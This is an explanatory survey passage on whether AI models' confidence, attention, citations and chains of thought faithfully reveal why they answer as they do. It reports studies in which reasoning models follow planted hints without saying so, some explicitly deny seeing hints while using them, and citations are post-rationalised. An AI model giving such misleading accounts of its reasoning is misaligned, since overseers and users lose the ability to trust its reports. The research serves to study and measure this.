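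Servajean and Servajean applied meta-*d′* to the stated confidence of three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 sentences for each model and task, the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the evidence available to the models.

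GPT-5's AUC varied between tasks, largely because some tasks were easier for it, but its ratio, which corrects for task difficulty, did not vary significantly. The same was true of DeepSeek. In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models that one of the two answers would be risky if wrong, and the models generally became more reluctant to give that answer.

Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves. A model could get a good ratio by detecting that some sentences are ambiguous, which another model could also detect. To test for privileged access, researchers would need to have other models rate the same answers. Researchers can study self-monitoring more directly by planting an activation in a model and asking the model whether it detects it.

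Meta-*d′* doesn't work for open questions, because *d′* is calculated from choices between two fixed answers. Cacioli instead measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known. For the quiz-taker, the figure would be about 12 per cent. For four small, older models answering trivia questions, it ranged from 15 to 30 per cent when Cacioli used answer probabilities as confidence. The most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the least informative confidence. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions.

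In medicine, Griot and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition that reliable medical reasoning requires. They used a set of questions called MetaMedQA. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses 1,373 of these questions with two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and the more recent gpt-5.5. It argues that metacognition is not one ability, and that four things may come apart:

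- having more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones
- noticing that the right answer is missing from the options
- recognising that the answer is unknown
- declining to answer

A doctor who relies on a model's confidence could therefore be misled when a question has no correct option, even if that confidence is usually justified. Steyvers and Peters likewise think that differences in method help explain why studies disagree about whether models can detect the limits of their knowledge.

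### Two loan officers with the same confidence

None of these scores depends on which cues the judge used. Suppose two loan officers each decide the same 200 applications. One looks only at debts and the other only at addresses. Each finds her cue clear in half the cases and unclear in the rest, and we later learn which decisions were right. Both officers have these results:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right decisions |
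|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 100 | 90 |
| 60 per cent | 100 | 60 |

Both officers are perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.70. If everyone with heavy debts lives in the same few districts, they may even make the same decision with the same confidence in every case. They would disagree about someone with heavy debts who lived elsewhere, but the 200 applications include no such person.

Suppose the officer who relies on addresses sincerely believes that she relies on debts. Her explanation is a confabulation, but the numbers in the table stay the same. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a person or a model can name the evidence they used. Poor calibration doesn't show that they can't, since an officer who claimed to be certain about everything might still report accurately how much weight she gave each piece of evidence.

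### Using confidence to inspect a judge

Confidence can still help an inspector decide which judgements to check. A teacher with time to check only 80 of the quiz-taker's 200 answers would find 60 of the 100 mistakes by checking the 80 low-confidence answers, but only about 40 by checking 80 at random. In Cacioli's study, the models with more informative confidence also gained more accuracy from skipping the questions they were least sure about, though four models are weak evidence of a general rule. Checking only the low-confidence answers would miss the quiz-taker's 40 confident mistakes, and a prejudiced loan officer may be confident about the decisions that most need checking.

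Answer probabilities can also make a counterfactual test more sensitive. Suppose a language model refuses a loan with a probability of 0.95 when the application mentions the applicant's religion and 0.70 when it doesn't. Refusal is the most likely answer both times, so comparing only the most likely answers would miss the effect of religion that the probabilities show. Probabilities suit this test better than the model's stated confidence, which may stay at the same round number or be affected by the mention of religion differently than the decision is.

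An inspector should be more cautious about treating confidence as a sign that an explanation is faithful, because a judge may have good reason to be sure of her decision and still be wrong about why she made it. Researchers would have to ask her separately how confident she is in her explanation, then check whether her explanations match the weights her decisions reveal more closely when she is more confident.

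## Systems built to show the evidence they use

A bank that can't trust its loan officers' explanations could have one officer highlight part of each application and a colleague decide from the highlighted part alone. Anyone could then see what the colleague had read. Engineers have built neural networks that work in a similar way. They have also found ways to measure how much each piece of text contributes to a model's answer without relying on the model's own explanation.

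### Attention weights as explanations

Many networks already contain numbers that look like a record of the evidence. When such a network reads a text, it turns each word into a list of numbers, *h*. An attention mechanism then gives each word a weight, *α*, and passes on the weighted sum

*c* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ

The weights add up to 1. If the word "noisy" gets a weight of 0.7 in a review of a flat, it does not necessarily account for most of the network's verdict. Researchers often implied otherwise by displaying the weights as coloured highlights.

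Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on tasks such as judging film reviews and spotting diabetes in hospital records. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is deleted, and how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input. For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by each of these measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ averaged about 0.3 for deletion and 0.37 for tiny changes.

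The agreement was much better, about 0.65 for tiny changes, in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The main network processed each text in both directions, so its *h* for "noisy" could also contain information about the surrounding words. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing caused the weaker agreement, because a weight on "noisy" is then not a weight on that word alone.

They also changed the attention weights and left everything else in the network as it was. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output, though it changed the output a great deal for patients whom the network had judged to be diabetic. A computer search could often find weights very different from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had given a high weight to "waste", and the search moved that weight to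 "was" without affecting the verdict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce such weights itself. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and with one weight per word, many different sets of weights can produce the same verdict.

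Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network to give the same outputs as the original while attending to different words. This worked on film reviews, where the two networks' outputs differed by only 0.014 on average, while their attention differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. That difference in attention is large, but smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found with a computer search that treated each text separately.

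They then gave each network's weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

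The original weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task. The second network's weights did much worse than the original weights on three datasets and just as well on a fourth, about anaemia.

Useful weights are not necessarily faithful, because a list of words that matter in film reviews could help the simpler model even if the original network reached its verdicts in some other way. The second network is also a weaker objection to attention than it seems, because two networks can reach the same verdict from different evidence, and each network's attention might correctly describe the evidence it used. The low agreement between attention and deletion is harder to dismiss. Jain and Wallace warn that neither of their comparison measures is a perfect standard and that many irrelevant words could lower τ, but the two measures agreed with each other considerably better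 than either did with attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention. Two networks that sorted news items did almost as well when every word had the same weight, so their attention could not have explained much. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide plausible explanations, but they advise caution to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation.

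*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers, not models that write text. Language models also have many sets of attention weights, because each layer contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, each with its own weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a standard way to combine them, *attention rollout*, which multiplies the weights from layer to layer to estimate how much of each original word reaches the final layer. Rollout accounts for some of the mixing that worried Jain and Wallace, but it still assumes that what a network attends to is what it uses.

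### Choosing the words before judging them

Jain and Wallace saw more promise in networks that can use only the words they display. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola described the best-known early design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). One part of the network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks out some of the words. Another part, the predictor, makes the judgement from those words alone. The two parts learn together from the texts and the correct verdicts, so nobody has to mark the important words in advance.

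Without further constraints, the selector could simply pass on everything. Training therefore minimises

*L* = prediction error + *λ*₁ Σ *z*ₜ + *λ*₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

Here *z*ₜ is 1 if the selector picks word *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction error is high when the predictor gets the verdict wrong. The middle term counts the selected words, so it favours short selections. The last term counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it favours unbroken phrases. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter.

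If the selector picks the phrase "quiet, bright and spacious" from the middle of a review, the penalty is 4*λ*₁ for the four words plus 2*λ*₂ for the switches at either end. For four words scattered through the review, the penalty would be 4*λ*₁ plus 8*λ*₂, because there would be eight switches.

The predictor does use the selected words, since it receives nothing else. But the selector reads the whole review, so the two parts can develop a code. Suppose almost every review contains both "the" and "a". The selector could work out the verdict, then pick "the" if the review is favourable and "a" if it isn't. The predictor would soon learn which verdict each word signals. The penalties used in training even favour this code, because the penalty for a single word is only *λ*₁ + 2*λ*₂, less than for the phrase about the flat.

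Replacing "the" with "a" would then reverse the predictor's verdict, so the selected word passes the counterfactual test. But it doesn't explain why the network rated the flat favourably, because the reasons are in the words that the selector read but left out.

A code would be harder to spot if it used sensible-looking words. The selector might pick "good" from every favourable review, even where the writer was only describing the weather. Anyone who saw the word highlighted would probably accept it as the reason.

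One way to discourage such codes is to train the predictor first, on complete texts, and then leave it unchanged while the selector learns. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) compares a method of this kind with others. The predictor then can't learn that "the" means a good flat. But because it was trained on whole reviews, it may respond oddly to fragments, and the selector can learn to exploit this. Researchers could also show the selected words to people, or to another predictor trained separately. If neither can tell what the verdict should be, the words are probably working as a code.

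### Named concepts between input and judgement

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, base their judgements on concepts that people understand rather than on selected words. One part of the network scores the input on each of a fixed list of concepts, and another makes the judgement from those scores alone. Training usually requires examples that people have labelled with the concepts.

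Suppose a bank's model scores each loan application from 0 to 1 on steady income, heavy debts and long credit history. It then calculates the log-odds of approval, the same quantity as *d* in the choices between flats, as

2 × income − 3 × debts + 1 × history

An applicant with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets a total of 1.8 − 2.4 + 0.6 = 0, which gives a 50 per cent chance of approval. A loan officer notices that the model has counted a loan the applicant has already repaid, and lowers the score for debts to 0.1. The total rises to 2.1 and the chance of approval to 89 per cent. The officer has corrected the mistake without retraining the model, and she can see exactly how much it affected the chance of approval.

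This works only if the scores mean what their names suggest. Suppose the bank trains both parts of the model together on past decisions that were biased against a religious minority. Religion is not on the list of concepts, but the model could predict the decisions better if its scores carried information about religion. It might score steady income at 0.90 for applicants from the majority and 0.86 for equally well-paid applicants from the minority. Both scores indicate a steady income, but if the second part of the model is more flexible than a weighted sum, it can learn to refuse people whose score is just below 0.88. Researchers call this *leakage*.

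Leakage also makes corrections misleading. An officer who raises the 0.86 to 1 because she has seen the applicant's payslips will think she has only corrected the income, but she has also erased the hidden signal about religion. If the decision changes, she will wrongly attribute the change to income.

The bank could round every score to 0 or 1. This would remove the difference between 0.86 and 0.90, but also legitimate information, such as whether an applicant's income is very steady or only fairly steady. The bank could instead train the second part separately, on concept labels supplied by people, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. Either change may make the model less accurate at predicting past decisions. If the listed concepts are not enough for the task, leakage can always improve accuracy.

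### Removing sources and measuring the effect

General-purpose language models have no bottleneck of this kind. A model that answers a question from several documents can use any part of them, as well as whatever it learned in training. Researchers can still find out which documents mattered by removing some of them. ContextCite, a method that Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is based on this idea.

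*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) explains the procedure. The researcher records the model's answer, removes a random selection of the sources, and calculates how probable the same answer is without them. After doing this at least a few dozen times, the researcher fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which sources were present. Each source's weight in the formula is its estimated influence. ContextCite also penalises the total size of the weights, so that most of them become zero. This suits long texts because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

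Suppose a model has three sources, A, B and C, and says that a bridge opened in 1932. Removing sources gives these results:

| Sources left | Probability of "1932" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.88 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.27 | −1 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.88 | 2 |
| C | 0.12 | −2 |

Leaving aside the penalty, a formula that starts at −2 and adds 3 for A, 1 for B and nothing for C fits every row. The model relied mostly on A, a little on B and not at all on C. The starting value gives the probability of the answer when there are no sources, here 0.12. If the model had learned the date in training, that probability might have been 0.9, and all three weights would have been close to zero even if every source gave the right date.

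Random removal also helps with redundant evidence, which a simple counterfactual test can miss. Suppose instead that A and B both give the date and either one is enough. The log-odds are 2 when at least one is present and −2 when both are missing. About a quarter of random selections leave out both, so a linear formula fitted to all the combinations gives each a weight of 2. The formula wrongly predicts log-odds of 3 when both are present, but its weights show that both sources matter.

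The same measurements can train a model to cite better. SelfCite, a method that Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, rewards a citation if the answer becomes less probable without the cited sources and stays probable with nothing else. Added together, these two requirements give the reward

log *p*(answer, cited sources only) − log *p*(answer, all the other sources)

In the original example, citing A earns log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Citing B earns −1, because the answer is more probable without B than with B alone. Citing A and B together earns 2. Citing all three also earns 2, since C makes no difference. The reward therefore has to be combined with a length limit to discourage padding.

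### Learning which attention to trust

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every answer it explains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore returned to attention, which the model computes anyway. In one of their examples, the model Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and answered that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One of its attention heads concentrated on the three field-goal distances in the report, but two others attended to apparently unrelated words, so averaging all the heads would make the useful one hard to detect.

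AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head by predicting the effects of removing sources. For a new answer, it multiplies each head's attention to a source by that head's coefficient and adds the results. Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring the sources for each later answer takes less than half a run. On question-answering and summarising tasks, AT2 predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every answer. A plain average of the heads' attention did much worse, especially on Phi-3.5-mini. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies much the same idea to regions of an image.

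These results suggest that both sides of the 2019 dispute were partly right. Attention contains information about what influenced an answer, but researchers need removal experiments to learn which heads contain it. AT2's explanations are both trained and tested on removal, so its success does not show that removal is the right standard.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a different check, in which the source of an answer is known. One text claims that Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the text, and one that answers "Newport" must have relied on what it learned in training. Sun tested how well one could tell which source the model had used from the words that various methods rated most important. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the source that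 those words removed, the same kind of measure that Cacioli used for confidence.

Attention from a single head in the last layer removed about 9 per cent of the uncertainty, as did *integrated gradients*, a widely used method that adds up the model's responses to small changes in the input. Masking words one at a time removed about 20 per cent, though this varied greatly between models and datasets. Sun's method uses the attention of the head that contributes most to the answer. It removed about 17 per cent in this test, and about 25 per cent, more than any other method, when the task was to tell which of two texts the model had used. However, it requires the competing answers in advance. Every method did worse on long texts, and Sun tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

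### Citations to sources that were not used

Chatbots that search for documents often add a citation to each sentence of an answer. Readers can check whether the cited document supports the sentence, but not whether the model used the document to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. A model can write that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then cite any document that agrees, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for documents to support it, so their citations can't be faithful in this sense.

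Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase added no facts, so a model that cited documents for their content should have ignored it. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when the document was about something else, 57 per cent when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for another statement.

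The study appeared at a conference in 2025. Its figure of 57 per cent is the share of citations that a planted phrase could attract under one condition, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The study had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added this control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. It made a great difference for documents that the model had already cited for something else. After the planting, between 79 and 90 per cent of answers cited such a document somewhere, but without the planting all of them did, because the researchers had chosen the documents on that basis. For relevant documents that the model had not cited for the statement, the rate without planting was zero by design, so any change was due to the planted words.

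In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model then gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to the document with the planted words, for questions from four datasets.

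| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Only R-Search on RAGTruth differed significantly from the original model, and it was worse. The rewards depended on the answers and, for R-Search, on the search steps, but never on the citations, so there was little reason to expect the citations to improve. However, the researchers gave the agents a fixed set of passages, although the agents had learned to search for themselves. They might cite differently when they choose their own passages.

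Khan and Bhuyan call about one citation in seven unfaithful on questions from Wikipedia, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The test shows that a few copied words can move some citations. The model may still have used the article about Ledger when it first cited it. The model also had instructions to answer only from the passages, and once those words were planted, the plot summary really did contain part of the answer's wording. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this other reading and say they have not checked by hand how often it applies.

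The test could also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answers from memory may keep citing the best-matching article no matter how many words someone plants elsewhere. So neither study measures how often an ordinary citation names a document that supports the answer but did not influence it. Researchers could estimate this by removing cited documents, alone and together with others that give the same fact, and checking whether the answer becomes less probable. If "Heath Ledger" is just as probable with no documents, the model didn't need the article it cited.

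## How well language models explain their answers without special training

Removing a document can show that a model's answer did not depend on it. Researchers can also add a cue that points to a wrong answer, then check whether the model follows the cue and whether its explanation mentions the cue. This *hint test* is a common way to check the explanations of general-purpose language models, which usually have no special training in reporting what influenced them.

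### The hint test

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, illustrate the test with a multiple-choice question about which culture built temple mounds and lived mainly on maize and squash. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question and correctly chooses the Mississippian culture.
2. The researcher asks again in a fresh conversation, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. The model switches to Hohokam.
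3. A second language model, the judge, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it attributes the answer to the professor's opinion.

The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations acknowledge the hint. In one response that passed, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In one that failed, it wrote only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

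Some answers would have switched without a hint. Chua and Evans found that random variation and small changes in wording altered 1 to 5 per cent of answers, while hints typically altered 10 to 30 per cent. So the hint may not have caused a few of the switches, and in those cases it is correct for the explanation not to cite it, as with some of the answers in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study.

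Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Chua and Evans, models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, did badly because they followed the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

### Results for reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained, mainly by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chua and Evans compared three of them with ordinary models. When the professor's opinion changed a model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described this influence 59 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base, did so 7 per cent of the time. The other two reasoning models scored 47 and 68 per cent, and the best ordinary model scored 13 per cent.

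The scores were lower for other hints. When a black square marked the suggested answer, the reasoning models acknowledged the square 17 to 35 per cent of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model gave this as its reason for changing its answer. That omission is less misleading than the others because the user already knows about the challenge.

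Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models learn not to mention hints. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that scores whole responses but can't detect that a hint changed the answer. The researchers had no access to developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score responses instead. It gave higher scores to responses that didn't acknowledge the hint, which is indirect evidence for their suspicion.

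In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint and measured how often they acknowledged the hints they used. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the overall rates as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint. When training by reward had made a model use hints more, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

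In February and March 2026, Young tested 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers to the ones they suggested. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints consistently more often.

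These figures are not good evidence that models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its earlier score. Young suggests this may be because the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, or the model had changed.

The rates also depend on the kind of hint and on how researchers score the explanations. The table compares the Claude judge with a method that searched for keywords and, if it found none, used a panel of three other models.

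| Hint that the answer is X | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose X in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is X | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden-looking tags give X as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects X | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
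| Someone got X from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed few answers and added no text that an explanation could mention.

According to the Claude judge, models acknowledged hints about cheating more often than they acknowledged social pressure. But the hint with stolen information also told the models to use it, so a model that mentioned this hint may only have been describing how it followed an instruction.

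*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) explains the gap between the two columns of percentages. The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, whereas the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on it. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with the professor, the explanation passed the keyword search but failed the Claude judge's check. The reverse happened in only two. The choice of method can also change how the models rank. For example, Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place to seventh under the Claude judge.

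The Claude judge's stricter standard suits the question of what drove an answer. If a model writes that the professor favours Hohokam, says it will work out the answer independently, and then chooses Hohokam, a keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the model has in effect denied the professor's influence. But Young did not check either method against human readers, so the Claude judge may wrongly reject some acknowledgements.

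### When the explanation leaves out the hint

A model that doesn't mention a hint in its explanation may still be able to do so. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three small models that failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of switched answers. The researchers then generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 0.9 for one model with 16 responses but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in tags or black squares, extra responses made little difference.

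Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions are incomplete explanations rather than false ones. The result does suggest that the first model could often name the professor, but it is less reassuring about any single explanation. If a model mentions a hint in one response out of eight, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is

1 − (7/8)¹⁶ = 0.88

Someone who reads only one response would still miss the hint seven times out of eight.

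Models may also mention a hint while reasoning but not in their final answer. Using keywords alone, Young found mentions in about 87 per cent of chains of thought but only 29 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young infers that models suppress what they have recognised, but the prompts asked them to select an answer, not to explain it, so a short final answer would leave out the hint along with the rest of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will rarely learn about the hint.

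Researchers could ask the model whether the hint affected its answer, as the interviewers in the stocking experiment asked shoppers about position. But the question suggests a cause, and a compliant model might agree even if the hint had no effect. Researchers would therefore also have to ask about hints that didn't change the answer, to see whether the model says they did.

Models may be more likely to leave out a hint when it gives them nothing to discuss. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint needs explaining because it conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, while a helpful one fits in without comment. If so, tests with misleading hints could overstate how often models acknowledge ordinary evidence.

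An unmentioned hint can also influence the answer through the written reasoning. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write down facts that favour Hohokam, and these facts might then lead it to choose Hohokam. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of such indirect effects, so an explanation that omits the hint can still help produce the answer. However, it would mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model looked for facts that favour Hohokam.

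An explicit denial is worse than an omission, because it can't be excused as an incomplete explanation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint. A judge that checks only whether a model acknowledged the hint gives such a denial the same score as not mentioning the hint at all.

### Predicting the next answer

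Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the hint test is becoming less useful because the most capable models increasingly ignore hints. This is less true of the models Young tested, which switched to the suggested answer in 20 to 45 per cent of trials on average. The test is also limited because a model could acknowledge every planted hint and still explain its ordinary decisions badly.

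Mayne and colleagues instead measure how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model attributes its diagnosis to a patient's age, a reader should expect that it might give a similar patient of a different age another diagnosis.

Researchers tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related cases. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whom a self-driving car should hit. Apart from the car dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from real datasets and differed in only one or two features. Using real cases avoids many of the impossible combinations of features that artificial edits can create.

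For each pair, another model, the predictor, saw the first case, the tested model's answer to it, and the second case. It guessed the tested model's answer to the second case, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

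For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the accuracy of predictions from 72.5 to about 82 per cent. In 1,000 predictions, that cuts errors from 275 to about 180, so the gain, or share of errors removed, is 95/275, about 35 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse. The 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The smallest Qwen 3 model did worst, but larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not consistently better than smaller ones.

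The explanations clearly helped the predictors, but not always by identifying the right cue. The predictors often expected a tested model to change its answer between the two cases when it did not. They made this mistake 17 to 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 per cent with it. An explanation could reduce this error just by making the first answer sound settled. The two most accurate predictors also benefited less, with gains of about 23 per cent by the same formula, so a careful reader may learn less from the explanations than the averages suggest.

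Mayne and colleagues also gave predictors the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought in place of their explanations. The chains of thought helped less than the explanations, although they were more than five times as long. Young, by contrast, found that chains of thought mention hints more often than final answers do. The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues asked for an explanation and a list of the most important factors, and Young did not.

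### Explanations that misled every predictor

In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. Some may have been merely unhelpful, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have guessed correctly without the explanation.

One of the misleading explanations concerned a version of the trolley problem. A self-driving car with failed brakes could go straight into a barrier and kill the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight, explaining that the car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve and kill the men.

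A rule against swerving would have produced the same answer both times, so it can't explain why the decisions differed. But each model answered each version only once, so one of its answers might have been a fluke. Repeating both versions many times would show whether sex reliably changed the choice.

Explanations helped least in these dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the gain in the dilemmas was −30 per cent, meaning its explanations made predictions worse.

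In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained this mainly by her job as a manager. It gave the opposite answer for a divorced black woman with the same job. Its first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, though we can't tell from this pair which of the two mattered. Across all the income predictions, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. They misled more often when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly struggle to describe complicated judgements rather than hide their biases.

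A model's stated confidence partly indicated how helpful its explanation would be. For every GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 model, explanations improved predictions more when the model had stated high confidence in its answer than when it had stated medium confidence. This was not true of all the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations improved accuracy by 17 percentage points with high confidence and 9 with medium. Confident answers may also be more stable, which would make them easier to predict regardless of the explanation.

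### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, regardless of its source. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same case. They used the top three models in each family.

| Family of the tested model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
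|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models did, and the differences were statistically significant. But the other models' explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

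One example suggests why a model's own explanation may help predict its answers better than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Claude stressed her low salary for someone of her age and education. When the second case described an employee with a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right when they had that model's explanation of its first answer, and wrong when they had the other model's.

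Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access. But Claude was explaining its own answer, not trying to work out why GPT-5.2 had given the same one, and it had no record of GPT-5.2's other decisions. The observers in Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes saw 100 choices and were asked to describe the person who made them. A comparable outsider would read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions before explaining the new one, and might well notice that tenure affects GPT-5.2's predictions. Without such a comparison, the advantage shows that models have different reasons and that their explanations partly reflect the difference, but not that an outsider couldn't discover those reasons.

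A model could also explain its answers better than others explain them without any access to how it reached them. Suppose GPT-5.2 generally treats a short tenure as a warning sign. It may do this once when it makes the prediction and again, separately, when it writes the explanation. The explanation would then be faithful but not grounded.

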